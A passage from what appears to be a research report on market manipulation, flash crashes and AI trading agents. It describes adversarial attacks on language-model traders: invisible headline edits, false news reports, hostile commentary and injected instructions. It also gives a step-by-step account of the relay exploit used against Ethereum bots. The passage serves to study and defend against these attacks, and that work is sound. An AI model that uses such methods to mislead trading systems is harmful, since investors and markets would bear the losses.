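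Eisenberg bought MNGO on platforms other than Mango, and WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged those purchases by their effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's code allowed. Subramanian's ruling therefore doesn't mean that anything a program permits is lawful.

### Fast bots as victims

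In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The bots made money by detecting other people's orders and trading before those orders went through.

Ethereum groups transactions into blocks and adds one about every 12 seconds. Orders waiting for the next block are usually visible to everyone. If a bot detects a pending order to buy a token, it can buy first, let the other person's purchase push the price up, and then sell. Traders call this a sandwich because the victim's order is between the bot's two orders.

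Many Ethereum exchanges set prices with a formula instead of an order book. A typical one holds a pool of dollars and tokens and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose it has $10,000 and 10,000 tokens, so a token costs about $1. A bot detects an order to buy $100,000 worth of tokens at any price. The bot first puts in $990,000 and receives 9,900 tokens, leaving $1 million and 100 tokens in the pool. The other buyer then adds $100,000 and gets about nine tokens. Finally, the bot sells its 9,900 tokens back for about $1,090,000, making a profit of roughly $100,000, ignoring fees.

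Paying $990,000 for tokens that were worth $9,900 a moment earlier is safe only if the bot's sale follows in the same block. The Peraire-Buenos found a way to break that sequence. Their preparations and the attack went as follows:

1. They set up 16 validators, the participants who take turns adding blocks, and put in about $880,000 worth of ether to do so, according to ForkLog. Most of this was a deposit that a validator can later withdraw, so the attack cost them much less.
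2. When one of their validators was about to add a block, they sent eight bait transactions, which were orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded.
3. The bots prepared their sandwiches and sent them to a specialist who assembled the block. A piece of software called a relay was supposed to hide the contents from the validator until the validator had committed to the block by signing its header, a short summary.
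4. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields contained zeros. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the contents anyway, as Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains.
5. The brothers built a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with their own sales, according to the indictment that DL News' *Court dispatch* describes.

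In the invented example, an attacker who owned 900 of the tokens, worth less than $900 before the bot's purchase, could sell them for $900,000 right after it. The real trades were just as lopsided. In one that prosecutors showed at the trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of tokens.

The bots' speed didn't help them because they had already sent signed orders and couldn't withdraw them when the block changed. A faster bot would have sent the same order sooner. The bots' safety depended on another company's relay software keeping information secret, which they couldn't control at any speed.

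Speed may have made the bots easier to trap. A person offered the chance to spend millions on an almost worthless token would want to know why someone was so eager to buy it. A bot that took time to check would lose ordinary sandwiches to its rivals, so competition favours bots that immediately take any trade that looks profitable. A fast firm racing its rivals faces the same problem with a false alarm, but here somebody had staged the false alarm to deceive the bots.

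The brothers planned the attack for months, prosecutors said, so the 12 seconds in the headlines are also misleading. They had time to study how the bots traded, and they needed to act quickly only at the end, using software they had already written.

Flashbots, which had created the block-building system, released a fix within 24 hours. The fix protected later traders but couldn't return the $25 million, because Ethereum has no exchange that can cancel a trade.

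### The Peraire-Bueno acquittal

US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* says no federal prosecutor had brought this type of fraud case before. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men of all charges on 16 November 2026, and Chowdhary reports that there will be no retrial.

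Prosecutors argued that the bait orders and the defective signature were both deceptions, and the bots' owners testified that they would have stopped the trades had they known what was coming. The defence replied that someone who places an order to buy a token makes no promise about which other orders will surround it. *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) also stressed that the supposed victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades, which were meant to profit at the expense of whoever had sent the bait.

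Clarke's decision depended on the two fields of zeros. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. The relay never read the fields, so the false entries "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of the system, but described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use. She also said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law.

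To an engineer, a field that nobody checks is a serious vulnerability. Under Clarke's reasoning, the same vulnerability helped the defence, because a false entry can't deceive software that ignores it. Owners of automated systems on such networks therefore can't rely on fraud law to make up for a missing check. Sarao's case was easier to prosecute because the law against spoofing concerns the trader's intent and applies even if no program is misled.

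### Attacks that leave no record

These cases are a poor sample of attacks on trading systems, because an attack has to be detected before it can appear in a court file or a newspaper. False news is the easiest to detect, since the company or government it concerns will usually deny it. Spoofing is harder to detect because its victims may see only a small price move that reverses. The official report on the 2010 crash didn't mention Sarao, although the investigators had access to the order records.

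Large attacks are also more likely to attract attention, so the average for known attacks tends to be too high. Suppose 100 attacks succeed, of which 10 take $100 million each and 90 take $1 million each. If investigators find all the large ones and a tenth of the small ones, they know of only 19 of the 100 attacks, and those took about $53 million on average. The average for all 100 is about $11 million.

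Failed attacks are even harder to find. A forged press release that an editor rejects doesn't move a price, and a spoofer whose orders nobody reacts to has little reason to confess. The known successes therefore show that a method can work, but not how often it works, how many traders lost money trying it, or whether spreading false information is usually profitable.

Prosecutors also narrow the record by choosing cases they expect to win. After the acquittals of Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos, they may bring fewer cases over blockchain exploits. The transactions would still be public, but there would be less testimony about how the attackers planned them.

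## Market-wide data on very fast crashes and speed races

Exchanges' price records cover every trade, including those in crashes that no regulator investigated, so researchers can compare thousands of events. Some data also show what type of trader was buying or selling.

### How often very fast crashes happen

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. In a crash, the price fell at least ten times before rising once, and lost more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same conditions in reverse. For a $50 share, the price had to move by more than 40 cents.

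If the data cover six full years, that is about 12 events per trading day across the market, but the average is misleading because the events cluster. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) used the same definition in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* and found 2,919 events in October 2008, or about 127 per trading day, as the financial crisis deepened. Over the four turbulent months they studied, the average event moved the price by 2.45 per cent in 413 milliseconds and 19 trades.

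Two later studies let us estimate the rate for a single large company's shares. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined companies in the S&P 500 index. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended the work to 2014 and 2021, with 100 heavily traded shares for each year.

| Study | Period | Companies | Events | Events per company per year |
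|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |

Much of the jump in 2021 comes from American Airlines shares, which had 444 events on 28 January, during a wave of buying that forced traders who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. Without those events, the rate for 2021 is about 10. The samples also contain different companies, and 2008 was a crisis year, so the table is poor evidence of a trend. It does suggest that automation alone doesn't set the rate, because software did more of the trading in 2014 than in 2007 and 2008, yet the events were no more common.

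Some shares are much more prone to these events than others. Morgan Stanley had 717 in two years. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124 and Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books and found offers at nearly every price in Apple's but many gaps in Goldman's, so the same order would have moved Goldman's price further.

### Machines, market rules or thin order books

Johnson and colleagues interpreted their 18,520 events as a sign that machines behave differently when people are too slow to take part. In an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they report that the sizes of events lasting more than a second fit a power law, a common pattern in which events become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. The pattern breaks down when they include shorter events. For crashes, the change begins at about 650 milliseconds, roughly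 the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice checkmate.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader picks among rules that respond to the last few price moves. A very fast program has to be simple, so it can look at only a few moves. With three past moves there are just 16 basic rules, so 1,000 programs would have to share them, about 60 to a rule. Programs that share a rule trade the same way at the same moment, so price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. With ten past moves there are 2,048 rules, and the swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders. This is again the problem of correlated error, here caused by a shortage of simple strategies.

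The model fits the data, but the data don't show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing their explanation from others may require traders' identities. A crash's short duration isn't enough to identify who was trading, because a single order sent by a person can also cause a crash in milliseconds.

Golub and colleagues blame US market rules. An exchange generally can't fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but this rule protects only the best price at each exchange, not the offers behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which trades through one exchange's order book immediately, if the trader also sends orders to take the best prices on the other exchanges.

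Suppose two exchanges each have a bid for 100 shares at $50.00. Below that price, the first has ten bids for 100 shares each, spaced five cents apart from $49.95 down to $49.50. The second has a single bid for 1,000 shares at $49.99. A trader sells 1,200 shares by sending 100 to the second exchange and a sweep order for 1,100 to the first. The price on the first exchange falls ten times in a row, by 1 per cent in total, so one order has produced a crash that meets the definition. The trader also receives $265 less than if the last 1,000 shares had gone to the second exchange.

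Golub and colleagues attribute 68 per cent of the 5,140 events in their four months of data to sweep orders. They attribute another 5 per cent to exchanges that forwarded part of an ordinary order to rivals and then filled the rest from their own thin books. They couldn't classify the remainder. About 87 per cent of the trades in these events were marked as coming from sweep orders. For comparison, they cite a finding by Wood, Upson and McInish that such orders made up 32 per cent of volume on 6 May 2010, an unusually frantic day.

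This weakens one of Johnson and colleagues' arguments. They doubted that a market rule was responsible, because a faulty rule about selling would affect only crashes, and spikes were about as common. But a sweep order works equally well for buying. Both accounts could still be right, since ordinary investors can't send sweep orders, and Golub and colleagues think high-frequency firms probably sent most of them. They couldn't test whether banning the orders would help, since traders might send other large orders instead.

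Braun and colleagues found that in 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, the best price in the book jumped by at least 0.8 per cent in a single step, enough to meet the size condition without any further trading. They concluded that large orders were the main cause and that people could have sent them. However, their records were precise only to the second, and a bid can also disappear because its owner cancels it.

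Henrichs and colleagues had much more precise records for 2014 and 2021, and their results point to cancellations. The largest jumps tended to come with small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best bid and best ask widened before the event began. Most events happened shortly after the main session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when the order book is filling or emptying. An order that causes a crash may therefore be large only relative to what is left in the book.

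They infer that it doesn't matter whether people or high-frequency firms are trading, because anyone can cancel an offer. That goes too far, since they didn't have the full order book and couldn't see who cancelled. Golub and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of their events nobody traded at the best displayed price, apparently because the trader had cancelled the offer before the public data feed could show the change, and few people could cancel that quickly.

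Many of the 18,520 events therefore didn't require programs to set one another off, because a single order in a thin order book was enough. Such feedback may have played a part in the rest, and it could also explain why the book was thin.

### How far prices recover

About a quarter of the events that Braun and colleagues studied had almost fully reversed after one trade, which suggests accidents that other traders quickly corrected. Fewer than 40 per cent had fully recovered after 100 trades, and about 30 per cent had regained less than a fifth of the move. The pattern was similar in 2014 and 2021.

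Many of these events may therefore not be flash crashes in the usual sense, since prices mostly recover after a flash crash. But 100 trades in a busy share can take less than a minute. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) reports an average of 18 trades every ten seconds for large companies on Nasdaq. Some prices probably recovered later, and others may have moved for a good reason.

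Trading can stay expensive even when the price recovers. In Golub and colleagues' data, the gap between the best bid and ask across all exchanges averaged 0.24 per cent in the minute before an event and 0.58 per cent in the minute after. For a $50 share, that is an increase from 12 cents to 29 cents.

### Who buys when prices fall

Researchers need data that identify high-frequency firms to find out whether those firms steady prices or make swings worse. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that mark trades by 26 such firms. According to the accepted text, a chapter of Sokolov's thesis, they divided trading in the 40 largest companies into 45.2 million ten-second intervals. After allowing for market-wide movements, they kept the most extreme 0.1 per cent of price moves. These moves averaged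 about half a per cent, 17 times the usual size.

During these moves, the high-frequency firms took an average of 2,296 shares from other traders' offers in the direction of the move, which would push the price further, and supplied an average of 2,539 shares to traders who were pushing it. On balance they traded 243 shares against the move, which steadied the price slightly. They also didn't seem to start the moves, since they had been trading in the opposite direction during the previous ten seconds.

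That small average hides two opposite results.

| | One company's shares moving alone | Two or more at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all events | 43% | 57% |
| Average size of move | 0.49% | 0.47% |
| High-frequency firms' net trading, per company | 1,296 shares against the move | 549 shares with the move |

When one company's shares fell alone, the firms were substantial net buyers. When two companies' shares fell together, the firms' buying and selling roughly balanced, and when three or more fell, they were net sellers. The firms supplied more liquidity during the largest moves than during smaller ones, so the size of the fall doesn't explain why they pulled back. This matters for the theory of cascades because firms that usually absorb selling begin to add to it just as the falls spread to more companies.

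Sokolov suggests that the firms were reaching their risk limits. A firm that buys shares in ten falling companies, rather than one, is more exposed to a fall in the whole market. He estimates that the firms' potential loss over the next ten seconds was $936 when one company's shares moved and more than $5,000 when over ten companies' shares did. The increase fits his explanation, but these are tiny sums for 26 trading firms, and he had no data on their capital or existing positions.

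Other researchers reach a less favourable conclusion about high-frequency firms. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that these firms consumed liquidity during flash crashes, even when the exchange was paying them to provide it, while slower traders bought at the reduced price. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied Nasdaq shares in 1.5-second intervals and found that high-frequency firms made extreme price moves significantly worse.

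The length of the interval could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose high-frequency firms sell 1,000 shares in the first second of a crash and buy 1,300 over the next nine. Over the full ten seconds they are net buyers of 300 and appear to have steadied the price, even though they were selling in the first second, while it was falling. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, avoided fixed intervals by following each run of falling or rising prices from start to finish. They found no evidence that the firms trigger extreme moves, but found that the firms worsen them. They also warn that the answer depends strongly on how researchers identify events.

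The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that high-frequency firms rarely start these crashes, and it agrees with what Kirilenko and colleagues found for the 2010 crash. Whether the firms help depends on whether their trading is measured over the first second or the first ten seconds. The Nasdaq data leave out the firms' trading on other exchanges, so a firm that bought on Nasdaq could have been selling elsewhere.

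### Crashes in many shares at once

Crashes often coincide, even on very short timescales. Of Braun and colleagues' 5,529 events, 18 per cent happened in the same second as at least one other. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, there were eight crashes in the shares of six energy companies.

In *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, Turiel and Aste (2022) looked for sudden jumps, up or down, in the one-minute prices of 300 Nasdaq shares from January 2017 to September 2020. When only a few shares jumped together, they were mostly thinly traded ones. When more than about five jumped together, the mix of companies changed and regularly included Apple and Microsoft, whose prices rarely jump alone.

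A thin order book can explain a crash in an obscure share but is unlikely to explain one that includes Apple. Turiel and Aste suggest that firms trading many shares may withdraw from all of them at once when they reach a central risk limit, which would fit the Nasdaq results. But they didn't identify traders or exclude price moves caused by news, and a surprise interest-rate announcement would also move Apple, Microsoft and many other shares in the same minute.

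### What speed is worth

Aquilina and colleagues used message data from the London Stock Exchange to measure how much traders gain by being faster. They counted an event as a race when one participant tried to take a standing offer, at least one other tried to take or cancel it at nearly the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

They applied this to about 2.2 billion messages about 350 companies over 43 trading days in 2015. A company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK shares, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

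Aquilina and colleagues found that races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, although the average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. These firms took about 80 per cent of the shares traded in races but supplied only 42 per cent of the offers, so much of the money went to them from other traders.

Race profits total about £60 million a year in the UK. Assuming that profits relate to trading volume and volatility in a similar way elsewhere, the researchers estimate a total of about $5 billion a year for the world's share markets. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The cost to an individual investor is trivial, about 42 pence for every £10,000 of trading. The races matter more to large investors, because eliminating them would reduce the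 cost of liquidity by an estimated 17 per cent.

Since 2015 the margins have become much smaller in some markets. The trading firm Mosaic is in a dispute with Eurex over rivals who start sending an order before they have finished reading the market data, which Mosaic says gives them a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic tried the tactic over ten sessions in April and May 2024. In futures on Germany's Dax index, it went from being first in 7 per cent of attempts to 28 per cent. Mosaic says the practice costs it €75 million a year. That would be more than the whole UK prize in 2015, but Mosaic extrapolated the figure from a short test and has a legal claim to support. Eurex disputes Mosaic's claims and says that firms using the permitted form of the tactic aren't breaking its rules.

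### Races on false information

The London figures measure a fast firm's advantage over slower firms that have seen the same news and drawn the same conclusion from it. The winner of a race therefore earns money by arriving first. The figures don't measure whether speed helps a firm whose information is false.

The method leaves out false alarms. If a program misreads a headline and buys shares that nobody else wants, there is no race because there is no second participant, and the program's loss doesn't reduce the estimated prize.

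When many firms believe the same false report, the method can count a mistake as a success. It values a race by comparing the price the winner got with the market price a short time later. Suppose a hoax appears and a firm wins the race to sell at $50.00. One second later the price is $49.90, so the firm seems to have made 10 cents a share. Three minutes later the company denies the report and the price returns to $50.00. If the firm hasn't bought the shares back by then, it has made nothing. About 20 per cent of the London races were unprofitable after one second, but the data don't show how many of the others would have been unprofitable after ten minutes.

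A racing firm has little time to check what it reads, because a one-millisecond check would take 100 to 200 times as long as the usual gap between the winner and the next firm.

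## Experiments that feed trading models false information

In a simulated market, researchers set a share's value and choose who receives false information about it. They can therefore run the same hour of trading with and without the false information and measure the difference.

### False orders

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market for one asset. Some traders ignore the order book and rely on their own rough estimate of the asset's value, while others also learn from which recent orders traded and which didn't when choosing a price. These learners usually make prices more accurate, but when a spoofer keeps a large false bid just below the best real one, they overestimate demand and push the price up. In a longer paper with the same title, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) found that in 28-trader markets, spoofing reduced the learners' profit by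 184 units on average and raised that of the traders who ignored the book by 19, compared with the roughly 18,400 that all the traders together could have made. In most of these markets, some traders still did best by learning from the order book, so they remained exposed to spoofing.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, altered real order-book data to fool neural networks. The networks used a minute of Nasdaq data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. One was right 36.6 per cent of the time for Ford shares, barely better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Adding orders worth about $24,000, or 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book, cut its accuracy to about 7 per cent. Random orders worth over $2 million cut it by only 3.4 percentage points.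 The researchers chose the $24,000 of orders using knowledge of both the network and what the market would do next, and no real attacker could know both. But a fixed set of orders prepared in advance on one model still misled the others in 12 to 40 per cent of the cases those models had got right.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) fooled three prediction models with changes to the data prepared in advance, even without access to the models. In the simulations in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), larger false orders did more harm to traders who read the order book, but only up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in simulated markets with high liquidity.

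Trading volume doesn't reliably predict which shares are safe from these attacks. Nvidia had about a fifth of Ford's volume in Goldblum and colleagues' data, but the researchers could barely fool the models that predicted Nvidia's price. An Nvidia share then cost about $180 and a Ford share about $9, so an attacker with the same budget couldn't adjust Nvidia's order book as finely.

Misleading a trader is also easier than profiting from it. In the 28-trader markets, Wang and colleagues gave the spoofer a simple strategy of buying one unit cheaply and selling it later. Spoofing between the two trades raised the average profit only from 201.8 to 206.1. They also tested a market that hides the best few prices on each side of the book, which makes a false order harder to place safely. A spoofer could send small orders to discover the hidden prices, but this cost more than it gained. *TradeGauntlet*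 (2026) tries a related remedy, a cap on how far displayed orders can move prices.

### False news

Attackers can also target a trading system through the text its language model reads. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that people can't see but that change how a language model interprets them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering the headlines on a single day lowered a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 at worst. Filtering the text before the model reads it could remove invisible changes, but not false statements written in ordinary words.

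Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested plausible false reports on an agent that traded 15 US shares using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The reports changed 62 per cent of the agent's decisions, while text that tried to give it new instructions changed only 14 per cent. The agent's job is to trade on news, so a false report can change its decisions without overriding any of its instructions.

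The 62 per cent figure includes any change in the agent's action or in the number of shares, even a switch from buying to doing nothing. None of 150 decisions changed when the researchers repeated them without an attack, so the changes aren't just random variation. When the researchers invented a specific event with an obvious direction, 87 per cent of the changed decisions went the way an attacker would have wanted. The same false claim could succeed every time or never, depending on how credible its wording looked.

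Some obvious defences did little to stop the attacks. Invented facts still changed 93 per cent of decisions when the agent used the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was no better at resisting them. Attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time when several agents debated as equals, but only 9 per cent when the agents reported to a central agent that made the decision.

Wang and Saxena tested three newer models in an earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They gave GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash an account with 300 shares and a series of recent prices, and sometimes added an unsourced report that the company was under official investigation. They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the Emulex press release and the Associated Press tweet. The table shows how often each model sold. When the models sold, they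 almost always sold all their shares.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

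Luna nearly always held its shares after the two reports of explosions, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time after the Emulex release, which also needed confirmation. It may treat news of an attack more cautiously than news about a company's accounts.

Gemini's results show a problem with testing models on famous hoaxes. When the Associated Press tweet included Barack Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold 96 per cent of the time. Gemini apparently recognised the event rather than assessing whether the claim was likely, which would not help against a new hoax.

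In one study, an unsourced report was enough to make the newer models sell, while in the other, GPT-4o-mini ignored some claims once the researchers had removed the signs of credibility. The newer models already owned the shares and had something to lose, but the prompts also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Traders who all read the same commentary

One misled trader rarely moves a market, so the larger danger is that many make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues compared seven language models and found that the more capable ones tend to share errors and habits. They measured capability with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not of trading. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same developer together explained 47 or 58 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test. The pattern is strong, but with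 only seven models, one or two unusual ones could account for much of it.

The next experiment simulated a market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the session and fell to $90 after two thirds. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily. With no random traders left, the gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was the smallest because it traded the most shares for each dollar of mispricing.

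This was a fairly easy test because the models received a noisy estimate of the share's true value every round and only had to buy below it and sell above it. A one-line program could probably have done the same, and random traders are a weak baseline. The price was more accurate on average as the share of language models grew, but it also became more volatile.

The benefit reversed when the models read hostile commentary. In each round, every model saw eight comments claiming that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that traders should use a lower figure. Suppose the true value has just risen from $100 to $120. The commentary implies that the share is worth only $92 to $96, so a trader who believes it sells at $100, even though the share is worth $120.

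All the models' orders pushed the price towards its true value when the commentary was harmless, but with hostile commentary the share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. Without random traders to dilute the mistake, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Adding more language models increased the error because they had all read the same comments.

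The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Each market contained only one language model alongside the random traders, so the traders using that model would have acted alike whether or not it resembled other models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a market with several capable models is riskier than one with several weak ones. Ross and colleagues also ran each hostile condition only three times and the version with accurate information five times.

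Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and did worst, which fits their argument. However, the comments made a false claim and also told the models how to trade. A more capable model may be better at following instructions, so it could do worst even if it was no easier to deceive.

### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena used the decisions of their three models to simulate a market with hundreds of agents. A share is always worth $100, and trading lasts an hour. Ordinary traders know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. Each agent manages 300 shares for an investor and decides once every 240 seconds, with the agents' decisions staggered. The interval comes from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design that took more than 240 seconds per decision in the researchers' tests.

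Ten minutes into the hour, the false report of an official investigation reaches about 14 in every 15 agents. An agent then sells with the same probability as the real model did in that situation, and if it sells, it sells its whole position in one order. Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. The report caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 per cent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6 per cent and recovered within minutes. The investors who owned the agents lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings.

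Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If someone sells s shares a second, the price stops falling when the ordinary traders are also buying s shares a second. The fall in dollars is therefore about

$$d \approx \frac{s}{80}$$

The table compares this estimate with the simulated results for the agents and for two large sellers that Wang and Saxena also tested.

| What happens | Shares sold per second | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
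|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, 120,000 shares in 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| One seller, 220,000 shares in 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, about 112,000 shares in 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The estimate works well for the two large sellers because they sell at a steady rate. The agents sell in blocks of 300 shares that sometimes bunch together by chance, and liquidity in this market drops when prices become volatile, so the price falls further. With 200 agents, the market almost always crashed, but it never crashed when liquidity stayed constant or when each agent split its sale into four orders.

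The market crashes after the headline because the agents all make the same mistake within about four minutes. These correlated errors cause nearly all of the fall, and loop gain, in which selling triggers more selling, contributes almost nothing. Luna never sold because of price changes alone, yet 400 Luna agents caused just as deep a fall as 400 DeepSeek agents.

### Agents that deepen a crash without an attacker

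Another version of the experiment uses no false information. An outside seller offloads 220,000 shares in five minutes, causing a fall of 9.2 per cent, about as large as the flash crash of 2010. The fall deepens to 17.3 per cent when 400 DeepSeek agents are present and to 10.8 per cent with 400 Gemini agents, but stays at 9.2 per cent with Luna agents.

Feedback matters here, and the models respond differently to falling prices. After a 6 per cent drop, DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases if its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold at a loss too, but it often bought more if it had just acquired its shares. These percentages are based on just nine answers per situation. To allow for this, the researchers resampled the answers at random, and 400 DeepSeek agents still usually deepened the crash to between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent.

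The crash was much worse when the DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240. At the faster setting, the price fell by 35.9 per cent. The agents' judgement was the same, but more of their sales reached the market while the outside seller was still selling.

The result seems to conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that language models can keep prices accurate, probably because the traders in that study received an estimate of the true value. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices and their own gains or losses, so they couldn't tell whether a falling share was underpriced or in trouble.

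### Why the exchange pause didn't start

US exchanges have a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which Wang and Saxena added to their market in simplified form. It prevents a large company's share price from moving more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Trading never stopped under this rule in any of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents.

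The agents sell too gradually to trigger the price limit, which is 5 per cent below the five-minute average. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average then covers one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, so it is $96.80 and the limit is $91.96, just below the current price. In a one-second fall, the average would still be almost exactly $100, so the limit would stop the price at about $95.

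Even when many orders push the price to the limit, the price must stay there for 15 seconds, and it may rebound sooner because ordinary traders keep buying. The limit probably blocked some of the sharpest drops, since the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 8.2 per cent instead of 9.6.

The pause did start in the crash with the outside seller, about twice per run, and reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent, still worse than the 9.2 per cent fall without any agents. The agents' orders stayed in the queue during the pause and went through afterwards because nothing had made the agents reconsider them.

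### Controls that worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that operate on the agents themselves:

- **Confirmation.** An agent ignores a headline until a second source confirms it.
- **Loss limit.** An agent can't hold more than 300 shares, and it must stop trading once it has lost 3 per cent of the value of a full position.
- **Automatic halt.** If the price falls unusually fast within a minute, software freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes without waiting for a language model.

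The table gives the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Confirmation only | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Confirmation works only against false news, because prices can fall without a headline. The loss limit is too slow to prevent every crash after a headline, since the first agents sell before they have lost anything. The halt works against both false news and price falls. Together, the halt and the loss limit prevented the agents from causing a flash crash or making one worse, whichever of the three models they used.

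A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than make it sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with an order to sell after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales caused losses for other agents, which then had to sell too. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was designed to interrupt this kind of chain reaction.

Ordinary trading by the agents sometimes triggers the halt. With 400 Gemini agents, it started 2.4 times in an hour when nothing was wrong. With both controls on, these agents traded less than half as much. Part of that drop came from the 300-share cap, which prevented agents with full positions from buying more. A 600-share cap gave almost the same protection. Raising the halt's threshold also reduced false alarms and made the falls in the crashes only slightly deeper.

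Confirmation can also fail if a second news outlet copies the first. When it failed for 200 of the 800 agents, chosen at random, the market crashed in 80 to 100 per cent of runs. That many agents can crash this market on their own. This suggests that the halt would protect the market only if nearly all the agents had it. One careful firm could limit its own losses but not those caused by other firms' agents.

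Published designs for trading agents mostly lack these controls. Wang and Saxena rated 15 of them and found none that described a halt that works without waiting for the language model. None combined a check on where news came from with confirmation by a second source. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss order that the released code doesn't contain.

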